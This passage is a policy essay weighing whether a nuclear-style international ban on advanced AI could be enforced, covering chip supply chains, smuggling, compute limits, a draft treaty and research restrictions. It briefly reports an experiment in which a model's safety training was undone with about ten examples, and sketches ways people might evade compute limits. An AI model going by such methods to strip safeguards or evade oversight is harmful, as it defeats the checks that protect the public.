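A critic of the Yudkowsky and Soares proposal argued online in 2025 that nothing like the nuclear regime would work for AI, partly because the reward for cheating grows as the limit gets stricter. If two rivals agree to keep 1,000 warheads each and one secretly builds 1,800, very little changes. If they agree to keep none and one secretly builds 800, the cheat may be able to dominate the other. The nuclear powers never faced this problem because they never gave up their weapons.

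The critic also thinks that far more people would want advanced AI than want nuclear weapons. Only armies, and perhaps terrorists, have a use for a nuclear bomb, and hardly anyone gets rich by building one. Advanced AI could make its owners very rich, so companies would campaign against the ban at home and some would evade it. The critic compares AI with illegal drugs, which reach buyers even inside prisons. Enforcers would have to worry about anyone with a data centre and a few hundred good engineers, instead of perhaps two dozen governments, and the critic expects policing them to intrude heavily on civil liberties.

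A nuclear weapon is also much easier to recognize than a dangerous AI. Nobody builds a nuclear weapon by accident, but a company might create a dangerous AI without knowing it.

One supporter of a treaty replied that governments want to survive too. A government that believes the warnings has no reason to cheat, and one that doubts them would still prefer its weaker rivals to obey the ban. The profits from an illegal AI may be less tempting than they look, because its owner would have to keep it secret and could not openly build an economy on it. Governments could also set a cautious legal limit on computing power without knowing exactly where the danger begins.

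The argument from survival is strong only if potential violators believe the warnings. Kim Il Sung and the Americans agreed about what an atomic bomb would do, but the most likely violators of an AI ban are people who think the danger is exaggerated or who trust themselves to control what they build. The supporter conceded that a country might make an AI that seemed obedient and use it to crush its rivals, or share it because its leaders sincerely believed this was best for the world.

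A limit set far below the dangerous level is more promising, because someone could break it without causing a catastrophe, and other governments would have time to respond. Nuclear inspectors rely on a similar margin, since they try to detect missing plutonium before anyone can turn it into a weapon. Such a margin would give the ban some of the nuclear regime's tolerance for failure. But the wider governments make it, the more useful computing they have to forbid, and nobody yet knows how wide it should be.

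### Would a delay be easier to enforce?

The supporter mainly answered that a ban only has to delay advanced AI, which might give researchers time to learn to build it safely. The nuclear record is encouraging here, since even determined countries have been slow to get the bomb. North Korea first asked for help in the early 1960s and tested a weapon more than forty years later. Iran bought its first centrifuge parts in the late 1980s and is not known to have built a bomb.

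A shorter ban also has fewer years in which to fail. Four countries have built their first nuclear weapon in the 56 years since the NPT came into force, or one every 14 years on average. If such failures happened at random at that rate, the chance of having none in T years would be e^(−T/14):

10 years: e^(−10/14) ≈ 49%

50 years: e^(−50/14) ≈ 3%

Neither figure would satisfy someone who thinks that a single failure means extinction. For a 90% chance of no failures, a ten-year ban could fail on average no more than once every 95 years, and a fifty-year ban no more than once every 475 years. The ten-year ban would have to work about seven times as well as the nuclear regime has, and the fifty-year ban about 34 times as well. These are not forecasts, since AI may be easier or harder to police than uranium. But if the failure rate is constant, the shorter ban can have the same chance of no failures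 with much less reliable enforcement.

A government that aims only to delay advanced AI can be more tolerant of violations, but only those that bring the danger closer without causing it. If it wants a ten-year delay, it can count a smuggled shipment of chips, a published algorithm, or a secret project several years behind the leaders as a few lost months each, while a government that wants to prevent advanced AI forever has to worry that every leak will eventually help someone succeed. But if somebody seemed about to build a lethal AI in the third year of a ten-year ban, the case for attacking them would be as strong as under a permanent one.

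The delay would also have to end. The NPT was first set to last 25 years, but its members made it permanent, and Matthew Barnett expected an AI pause to go the same way. Falling training costs could push governments to tighten the rules each year to keep the ban working. Governments could set an expiry date that only a new agreement could extend, so that the ban's supporters would have to win the argument again. Opponents of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran attacked it because it had limits that expired. People who believed that ending an AI ban would lead to human extinction would have a much stronger reason to keep extending it.

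## Could AI chips be controlled as fissile material is?

Every nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can count and guard. Falling training costs would matter less if every dangerous AI also required something that inspectors could count and guard. Supporters of a ban think specialised computer chips come close. Companies train the most advanced AI systems on thousands of these chips at once, and very few firms can make them.

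### A narrow supply chain

An AI chip performs many simple calculations in parallel. Analysts measure chips against the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. One H100 can perform about 10^15 (a thousand trillion) operations a second, and a newer chip may count as two or more "H100-equivalents". Each operation is called a FLOP, and analysts usually measure the size of a training run by the total FLOP it uses.

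Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the industry, Taiwan produces 92% of the most advanced logic chips, one firm supplies about 86% of AI chips, and three firms make the fast memory that sits beside them. A new chip factory typically takes three to five years to build (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

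Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the AI chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

Large groups of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much power. In January 2026 the world's AI chips had a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100-equivalents and needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At that rate, roughly 0.67 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a site with 100,000 of them needs about 67 megawatts, as much as a small city.

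Chips are in some ways easier to control than plutonium. They are separate items with serial numbers, so an inspector can count them like fuel assemblies, without allowing for material stuck in pipes. They also become obsolete or wear out within a few years, while plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. If chip factories closed, the stock of useful chips would shrink without anyone destroying any.

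But the factories are expanding. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a data page from a research group that tracks the industry, shows that the computing power of newly sold chips is doubling about every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, the American company Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips with computing power equal to that of 2 million H100s.

### What smuggling shows

American export controls are the best test so far of whether governments can keep track of AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The paper assumes that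 about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion.

Smugglers often used simple methods. American prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Super Micro of sending about $2.5 billion worth of machines to China through a Bangkok company. To fool compliance officers, the smugglers allegedly used a hair dryer to peel the labels off real machines and then stuck the labels on dummies, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Officials said Nvidia should have noticed that the Bangkok company did not have the 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed for its purchases. Nvidia replied that a startup's plans to grow were no reason for suspicion.

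Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that such heavy servers could hardly be smuggled. In August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged several people with using forklifts and shipping containers to smuggle 74 of them into China, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. In December Huang told a Senate committee that he believed his company's chips were being smuggled. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* reports that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on compliance with export law.

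Some Chinese companies did not need to smuggle chips because they rented them in Southeast Asia over the internet. The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* explains that American rules had restricted where a chip went but not who used it remotely, a gap that Washington has since moved to close. Unlike enriched uranium, which a country must physically have to use in a bomb, a chip in Malaysia can train a model for a company in Shenzhen.

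An international ban need not leak as badly. Buying these chips is legal in China, so Chinese police had no reason to look for them. American policy was also inconsistent. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the government approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, more than the estimated total smuggled by the end of 2025. If both countries joined a ban, the police in each would be looking for hidden chips, though a government could still hide some of its own.

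### The limits in a draft agreement

The most detailed plan for controlling chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation where Yudkowsky and Soares work. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty for the United States, China and any other countries that would join. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set these limits:

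- Nobody may train a new AI model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Anyone who wants to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first show inspectors the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP for further training of a model that already exists.
- Any cluster of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared and monitored facility.

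The top limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous, leaving a margin for better training methods, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster. They could find the biggest data centres quickly, and intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with around 10,000 chips. The researchers are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

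Most owners could keep their data centres and continue running existing models such as those behind ChatGPT. The NPT made a similar bargain, letting countries without nuclear weapons keep their power stations. But the chip rules would have to cover much more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and served around a billion users. AI chips are already as common in ordinary business as planners in the 1970s expected plutonium to become.

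### How much could sixteen chips do?

Suppose someone runs 16 H100s, just within the limit, for a year at half speed:

16 × 0.5 × 10^15 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP a second

8 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a year

At that rate, a cheat would need four years to reach the banned level of 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, because they assume the chips use a less precise number format that allows twice as many operations a second.

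But researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use the common estimate that the requirement falls threefold each year. If *t* is the number of years before a year-long run on the 16 chips would match a 10^24 run with today's methods, then:

2.5 × 10^23 × 3^t = 10^24

3^t = 4

t = ln 4 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.26 years

So a cheat could begin the run about 15 months from now and, a year later, have a model roughly as good as one that today takes 10^24 FLOP. With the less precise number format, the cheat could begin in less than eight months.

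The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or possibly as often as every five, which would be about a 5.3-fold reduction a year. In a later online post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher estimated a 16-fold or 60-fold yearly reduction from models released between 2023 and 2025, depending on how he averaged the data. He called it a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

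The table repeats the calculation for each rate and shows how long it would be before the 16 chips could match a run of 10^26 FLOP, a size that Belfield describes as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Wait to match 10^24 FLOP | Wait to match 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15 months | 5.5 years |
| 5.3-fold | 10 months | 3.6 years |
| 16-fold | 6 months | 2.2 years |
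| 60-fold | 4 months | 1.5 years |

Matching a 10^24 run would not be alarming by itself, because the draft sets that limit below the level its authors expect to be dangerous. The last column matters more, and it probably overstates how fast a cheat could move. The rates come from years in which large companies ran experiments on very large clusters and published some of the results. The draft would restrict that research too. Some of the recent gains probably came from training small models on the output of larger ones, which helps a cheat catch up with the best existing model but may not help it go much further.

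Progress can also come in jumps, which are harder to plan for. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7.2 on its own, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A secret invention of that size would make the 16 chips' yearly work of 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP equivalent to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Nothing like this has happened to plutonium. Designers have reduced the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, but the physics of the chain reaction sets a minimum. If the amount had fallen by two-thirds each year, the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg would have become about 33 grams after five years. Inspectors would have had to worry about amounts that a large plant loses in its pipes.

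### Copies, scattered chips and gains after training

Someone who steals a trained AI model gets the finished product and can copy it as easily as any other file, whereas A. Q. Khan's customers still had to produce their own fissile material after buying his centrifuge designs. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, make this their main objection to an IAEA for AI. They argue that software, unlike uranium and plutonium, is intangible, has countless ordinary uses and is almost impossible to contain once people share it openly.

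Many capable models are already public. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and they accept that nobody can stop people from using the released ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes 2026) describes free tools that let people run compressed versions of such models on home computers. It also cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. No limit on computing could catch changes that small. The draft's 10^23 limit on further training is meant to stop much larger improvements to old models.

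Someone could also try to evade the limit by splitting a training run across several sites. Four groups of 16 chips, each just within the limit, could in theory perform 10^24 FLOP in a year, with chips costing about $2 million in total. Each group would draw around 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. The draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so this would be illegal, but the police would see only four small sets of computers. Training over the internet is slower and less efficient, and the draft would restrict research into improving it.

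The amount of computing used in training is also a weaker guide than it once was to what a model can do. Since 2024, companies have improved results by having models calculate more before they answer. They also run many copies as agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run such agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Scher and colleagues say it is much harder to check whether an existing AI is doing dangerous work, such as research on a more powerful AI, than to check whether someone is training a new one. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Models have improved since, so that judgement needs testing again.

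### Checks built into the chips

Some of these problems would be easier to solve if chips could report on their own use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines several such mechanisms. A chip could have a built-in cap on the number of operations it performs. Under offline licensing, a chip would stop working unless its owner regularly obtained a new permit. Engineers could also limit which chips can exchange data at high speed, since training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one.

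Under other proposals, inspectors would learn very little about what a company is doing. In one that Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded questions to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns nothing about the work itself, so this check would be less intrusive than a nuclear inspection.

Chip security good enough to resist a capable government is not ready. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Adding it to existing chips might take another year or two. Until then, their plan would use on-site inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. If these could not rule out illegal training, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

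Older chips are a further difficulty. Someone with a hidden stock could simply never install the new software. Since sales grow so fast, today's chips will soon be a small share of the total, but Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever share they represent. The smuggled chips show why. At half speed, 660,000 H100-equivalents could in theory perform:

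660,000 × 0.5 × 10^15 ≈ 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP a second

10^24 ÷ (3.3 × 10^20) ≈ 3,000 seconds, or about 50 minutes

No real training run would divide up so neatly, and the chips have many different owners. But about 760 hidden chips could reach the same total in a month. That is 0.004% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025, whereas inspectors at a plutonium plant worry about an error of 1%.

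Better chip security also would not stop algorithms from improving. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that improved methods would soon make any fixed limit outdated, and suggest that an expert panel lower it whenever a model reaches a given level of ability with less computing. This would keep the limit meaningful, but each reduction would bring smaller and more ordinary computers under the rules.

### Acting early

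Supporters of a ban answer many of these objections by urging governments to act soon. Inspectors now have to find a few thousand large buildings at most, and the chips inside come from a few factories. If sales keep doubling every nine months, the world's computing power will be about six times larger in two years. The supply chain may also become less concentrated. The Chinese company Huawei said in September 2026 that its next AI chip would be ready early in 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. However, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

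Scher and colleagues think the most important deadline is the training of the first dangerous model. Before then, inspectors would mainly have to prevent large training runs. Afterwards, they would also have to find every copy of the model and monitor how people use the chips that could run it. Ayres similarly advised deciding early about plutonium, but he did so before a plutonium industry existed, while governments would now be limiting an AI business with a billion customers.

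Governments would therefore have to act on the proposal quickly, though most are not convinced of the danger. The proposal acknowledges that there is no political will for the full agreement and suggests starting with smaller steps, such as exchanges of information between governments. These would help with chips that companies have declared, but would not stop research or uncover a hidden stock of chips.

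### Home computers

The draft does not claim that chip limits would work forever. If the computation needed for training kept falling threefold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall just as fast to give the same protection, to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. By the draft's measure, a top gaming graphics card has roughly a third of the capacity of an H100, so the limit would be a single card after about three and a half years.

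Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that trying would be "certainly not morally desirable" even if it worked. This concedes an important point to Matthew Barnett, who expected a lasting ban to lead to surveillance of ordinary people. Scher and colleagues propose to avoid that outcome by restricting research, so that home computers never become powerful enough to matter.

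The two sides agree about where a ban on chips alone would lead, but disagree about whether governments can slow algorithmic progress. If governments cannot, either the ban would have to end or the searches would have to extend to private homes. The authors have said which of these options they think is wrong, but governments convinced that a single violation could kill everyone would be under great pressure to choose searches.

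## Could an AI ban keep enforcement through states and a limited mandate?

Restricting research might spare home computers from searches, but someone would still have to enforce the restrictions. The IAEA has managed with inspectors who deal only with governments and look only at nuclear matters. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives full rules on who would decide, inspect and punish under an AI ban, so it is a good test of whether such a ban could keep those limits.

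### Two governments in charge

On paper, the draft leaves enforcement to states. Each government outlaws the AI training that the draft prohibits on its own territory, creates an agency to police research, and sets the penalties. An international office, the Coalition Technical Body, coordinates inspections, receives chip registers, and proposes changes to the limits.

An Executive Council supervises the office. At first it has two members, the United States and China, which appoint the office's Director-General and fund the office. Both must agree before the Council takes any new step, and either can veto the office's decisions. The Council may invite other countries to its debates, but they have no vote unless it makes them members.

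Only the Council can amend the treaty. Other countries may suggest changes, which the Council can ignore, and an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's members agree. One amendment to the IAEA's Statute has been pending since 1999, but the United States and China could expand the AI ban whenever they both wanted to.

If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could act even sooner, lowering the limits on training and chip clusters or widening the definition of restricted research for thirty days without anyone's approval. The speed of AI development is a reason to allow this, but the draft deliberately removes the slow consent that helped restrain the IAEA.

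*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar proposal on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, spreads power more widely. Its council has fifteen members, the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected ones, and none has a veto. If the members cannot reach consensus on a new limit within 24 hours, a majority of those present decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six governments could widen the research ban for the whole world. The Soviet Union rejected a plan without a veto in 1946, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China now agreeing to let other countries outvote them. The two-member council is more realistic, but it wins over the strongest countries by giving the rest almost no say.

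### Rivals and partners

The rivalry between the United States and China would restrain the enforcer to some extent. Either country could block an inspection of itself, a lower chip limit or a wider research ban, so neither could easily use the international office against the other.

Other countries could not rely on the veto, because it would protect them only when one of the two governments wanted to. The treaty could exist only if both governments were frightened enough of AI to sign it, and the nuclear record suggests that third countries have the least protection when the great powers agree. The great powers agreed when the Security Council imposed its demands on Iraq in 1991 and when it ordered every country to pass new laws in 2004. Washington and Moscow cooperated for decades to stop the spread of nuclear weapons without setting up a joint police force, but they could live with an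 occasional failure. Scher and colleagues write that a successful dash for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

Whether the two rivals would have to coerce each other depends on what they believe. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, discussed this in a 2026 essay on slowing AI development. Suppose a government thinks the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, racing too looks sensible, because it lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. If the rival holds back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning might not be worth that.

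Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to, so an agreement might last without an authority above them both. But a government that estimates the danger at 1% would race regardless of what its rival did. The coercion would therefore fall mainly on governments that did not share the fear, and under the draft most of them would have had no part in writing the rules.

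### Inspecting needs a vote and bombing does not

If a country seems to be hiding a project, another member can ask for a "challenge inspection", which the United States and China must both approve. The suspected country then has 24 hours to open the site, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. The country can object to particular inspectors and does not have to accept more than 20 such visits a year. These powers are stronger than those of the IAEA, which needs the state's agreement for a special inspection.

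Any member with "credible evidence" that somebody is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb it, all without the Council's approval. The member should try sanctions and diplomacy first unless there is no time. The other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the attack but decides by consensus, so it apparently could not condemn an American or Chinese attack without the attacker's own vote.

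The veto therefore restricts inspections, when it is needed more to restrict the use of force. If American intelligence agencies suspected a data centre in a country friendly to China, China could use its veto to stop inspectors from visiting but not to stop an air strike.

Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet worm, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents. Inspectors lost access after both bombing campaigns, and neither campaign had clear Security Council authority. The draft would authorise similar attacks in advance as self-defence.

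The paper replies that threatened governments will attack anyway, and that explicit rules can at least set limits. Its draft forbids using an attack as a pretext for regime change, seizing territory or taking resources. The attacker must state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. The NPT has no such rules, and the American and Israeli calls in February 2026 for Iranians to take over their government would have been hard to reconcile with the draft's limits. These limits are an improvement only if somebody can enforce them against the attacker, and the Council could not enforce them against its own members.

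Another clause makes accusations easier by treating any unauthorised training that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its real purpose. In 2023 a run at the draft's top limit cost roughly $1 million, according to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, so a company that trained an oversized translation system would have the same legal status as a secret weapons project. An attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate. But the accused country would have to overcome a legal presumption, and Iraq's experience shows that this can go badly even for a country with nothing to hide.

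### Who could refuse?

Countries that stayed out of the AI treaty would not be able to buy AI chips or chip-making machines from members. If they began a forbidden project, they would also face sanctions and possibly attack. India, Israel and Pakistan faced consequences for staying out of the NPT, but the NPT did not authorise anyone to bomb them. Taiwan is a special case because China claims the island and the AI treaty could not work without Taiwan's chip factories. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the rules without signing, as it already does with the NPT.

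Leaving the AI treaty would also be harder than leaving the NPT. An NPT member can leave after three months' notice, and the treaty does not require it to hand over its reactors. A country leaving the AI treaty would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, export or destroy its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It could still face attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues wanted to avoid a repeat of North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the NPT and later tested nuclear weapons.

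Nobody could easily make the United States or China surrender its chips if it withdrew from the ban. The paper therefore mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's data centres, or new chips that would stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. Such a switch would give its holder power over anything that depended on the chips, which by then might include banks and hospitals. The IAEA has never had a comparable power, such as the ability to switch off a country's electricity. A government could threaten to use the switch in a dispute over trade or Taiwan, so its power would reach far beyond AI even though the written mandate would not.

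### What the inspectors would see

The draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the two strongest countries would have to accept inspection of their own industries. American and Chinese officials could be permanently present in each other's data centres. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might think this unfair.

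A data centre also holds far more private information than a nuclear plant does. It may store the messages, medical records and business plans of thousands of customers who have never trained an AI model. For training runs above the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP, officials could read all the code and data, which could include health records, bank details and classified documents. The owner would supervise and log the officials' access, and the officials could not take data away. But to check what the chips were doing, inspectors might also repeat a customer's computations and so learn something about the customer.

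The draft requires the international office to give the United States and China everything it learns, unfiltered, so a German company that registered a training run would be reporting to Washington and Beijing. The IAEA's standard agreement forbids its inspectors to pass what they learn to other governments. The draft requires this sharing because neither power would trust the other's word or an international official's. But a treaty need not require it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* keeps such information inside its agency unless the agency finds a violation.

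Under the AI treaty, a government could complain to the Council, but a company or researcher could turn only to the courts in their own country. Neither version of the treaty sets up a court like the one that hears companies' appeals in Euratom.

### Why the ban would reach research

Better algorithms would weaken a fixed chip limit every year. Approaches to AI other than the neural networks that now dominate might need much less computing from the start. Scher and colleagues think there is a lot of room for improvement, because people learn from far less data than today's models need.

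In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett used Carlsmith's estimate of the human brain's computation to argue that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP. That is exactly the draft's top limit, so if Barnett is right, the limit would be safe only as long as nobody found much better methods.

The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on splitting training across scattered chips, on better chips, and on better ways of making them. Chips are included because, by Barnett's figures, the price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945. He therefore thought a ban that raised the cost of hardware by 1,000% might delay AI by only a decade.

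The international office would allow some restricted research under supervision and prohibit the rest. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. AI research for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or designing materials, would stay legal as long as it did not advance "general cognitive capabilities". That boundary is much harder to define than a list of uranium, plutonium and thorium, because a cheaper way to train a medical model may also train a better chatbot. The office would decide such cases and could change the boundary. Scher and colleagues concede that even their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers.

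Nuclear controls could work despite the spread of knowledge because knowledge alone was not enough to build a bomb. Readers of The Progressive's article on the hydrogen bomb still lacked the plutonium to make one. But anyone with enough chips could immediately use a published AI training method.

### Interviewing the researchers

Scher and colleagues think the group to watch is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The big chip and hardware companies employ about a million people, and millions or tens of millions more know the basics.

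American and Chinese officials would interview people who had done restricted research or worked in related fields, and someone from the interviewee's own government could attend. The international office would track where these people worked and could place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would also have these people's "whereabouts" monitored.

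If each interview took an official one day, interviewing 5,000 people a year would take about a third as many days as IAEA inspectors spent at nuclear sites in 2023. Interviewing all 70,000 conference-goers would take five times the IAEA's total. A handful of rich governments could afford even that, so a tight budget might not limit this system as it has limited the IAEA.

Interviews would not find a secret government project, though. Iraqi scientists were afraid to talk to inspectors in 2003, and researchers interviewed with an official from their own country in the room would have the same reason to stay silent. The draft tries to address this by offering whistleblowers and their families asylum, cancelling contracts that forbid them to speak, and treating retaliation as a breach of the treaty. Nuclear safeguards give informants no such protection.

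Some precedents for controlling research are mild. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain genetic engineering experiments, and the pause soon ended after a conference at Asilomar in California produced safety guidelines. Twenty years later, foreign governments set up a centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work. These approaches may work less well for AI. The biologists chose their own rules and the Soviet scientists badly needed the money, whereas AI researchers are often well paid and many reject the case for a ban.

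American controls on encryption are a closer match. Until 1996, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and that year a federal judge in California ruled that computer code was speech protected by the First Amendment. A ban on publishing training methods would face the same objection in American courts, but not in countries without independent courts.

The draft partly supports Barnett's fear for free speech, since it would outlaw teaching or publishing certain ideas. But Scher and colleagues reply that most researchers obey the law and want a respectable job, so cutting off funding and publication would slow the field greatly without a police state. Carlsmith agrees that a government that seriously tries to ban research at home can usually deter most of it, as governments already do with some work on weapons.

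Carlsmith thinks the real difficulty is between rival countries. The United States might be able to confirm that China was building no new data centres, but could hardly be sure that no Chinese laboratory was secretly working on algorithms. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years while belonging to a treaty that banned such weapons but had no effective inspections. Carlsmith calls the surveillance needed to rule out secret AI research "extremely scary", much more so than anything needed to control chips. A moderately effective research ban could therefore be fairly mild, but a nearly perfect one could not, and enforcers would want the nearly perfect one if a single secret success could kill everyone.

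### The trade-off between chips and research

The less a ban restricts research, the more closely it has to watch computers. The draft's limit of 16 H100s equals about 48 top gaming cards, so it could fall 48-fold before it reached a single home computer. If better algorithms force governments to divide the limit by *g* each year, it gets there after *N* years when:

g^N = 48, so g = 48^(1/N)

For a ban of 3.5 years, g ≈ 3

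For a ban of 10 years, g ≈ 1.47

For a ban of 50 years, g ≈ 1.08

Algorithmic efficiency is usually estimated to grow by about 200% a year, or threefold. At that rate, a pause of about three years could leave researchers alone and stay out of people's homes, although inspectors would eventually have to track individual H100s. For a ten-year ban, governments would have to hold gains to about 47% a year. For a fifty-year ban, the limit would be about 8%, which would mean stopping nearly all the research, in every country, for two generations.

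The sum leaves out a few things. Home computers would also have to stop improving. The draft's limit includes a safety margin, which would give governments a little more time. Controlling chips would also slow research, because testing new algorithms takes a lot of computing. A strict chip limit would therefore partly achieve what a research ban would, so the trade-off between them is not one for one.

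Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion from a different calculation. If algorithms improve at the usually estimated rate, someone with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and someone with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. He thinks that limits on chips alone could work for a few years, perhaps somewhat longer, but that progress in algorithms may be a fatal problem for a pause of several decades.

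### Would doing without a ban concentrate power even more?

Scher and colleagues address the objection "Won't this plan enable authoritarianism?" They concede that governments could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and a register of researchers, but they think the present course is far more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, possibly permanently and with little public oversight. They argue that a ban would give societies time to prepare. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports and restricts nuclear research, and that joint control, narrow powers and transparency could limit abuse.

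This is a strong answer to anyone who wants to leave the AI companies alone. But the comparison assumes that someone could control a superintelligence, and the authors expect that anyone who built one soon would fail to control it and everyone would die. The danger of a permanent dictatorship therefore matters most to readers who doubt the main reason for the ban. Those readers could prefer a smaller remedy, such as national licensing of AI companies, which would not require a research ban or a register of scientists.

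Existing American surveillance is weak reassurance. It shows that a government can gather such powers, and not every country has the courts and press that sometimes check them in the United States. The draft would require every member, including dictatorships, to have an agency that tracks scientists and punishes forbidden research. The IAEA also works with governments that mistreat their citizens, but it has never asked them to police what people publish.

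Carlsmith worries most about how AI development would restart after a ban. An American regulator can certify aircraft without building any, so several manufacturers can keep competing. An international body that judged whether a new AI was safe would have to study its methods, and each government would expect its rivals' officials to steal them. The obvious solutions are to pool everyone's secrets in one joint project or to let the strongest country decide for the others. Either would put the most powerful AI in very few hands. Scher and colleagues list a "globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for lifting their ban, so their plan could lead to the outcome Carlsmith fears.

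He accepts that an unrestrained race would also concentrate power, and he leaves open which danger is greater. He suggests splitting oversight among several independent bodies, publishing what they do and setting an expiry date for their powers. The draft provides for a review conference every three years but has no expiry date, and it leaves open the conditions for ending the ban. Its authors suggest that, besides proof that AI is safe, world leaders might require progress on unemployment, concentrated power and instability between countries. No government can declare those problems solved, and a ban that waited for them would exist partly for reasons that have little to do with extinction.

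Barnett adds that the effects might outlast the ban. Decades after reunification, East Germans are much more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians, and he thinks a culture of surveillance and distrust could persist in the same way. One country's voting habits are weak evidence. But the danger grows the longer the ban lasts, and so does the amount of research governments would have to suppress.

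In the table, the short pause is a three-year limit on chips and large training runs. It does not restrict research, and it expires unless governments agree to renew it. The indefinite ban is the draft by Scher and colleagues, kept in force for decades.

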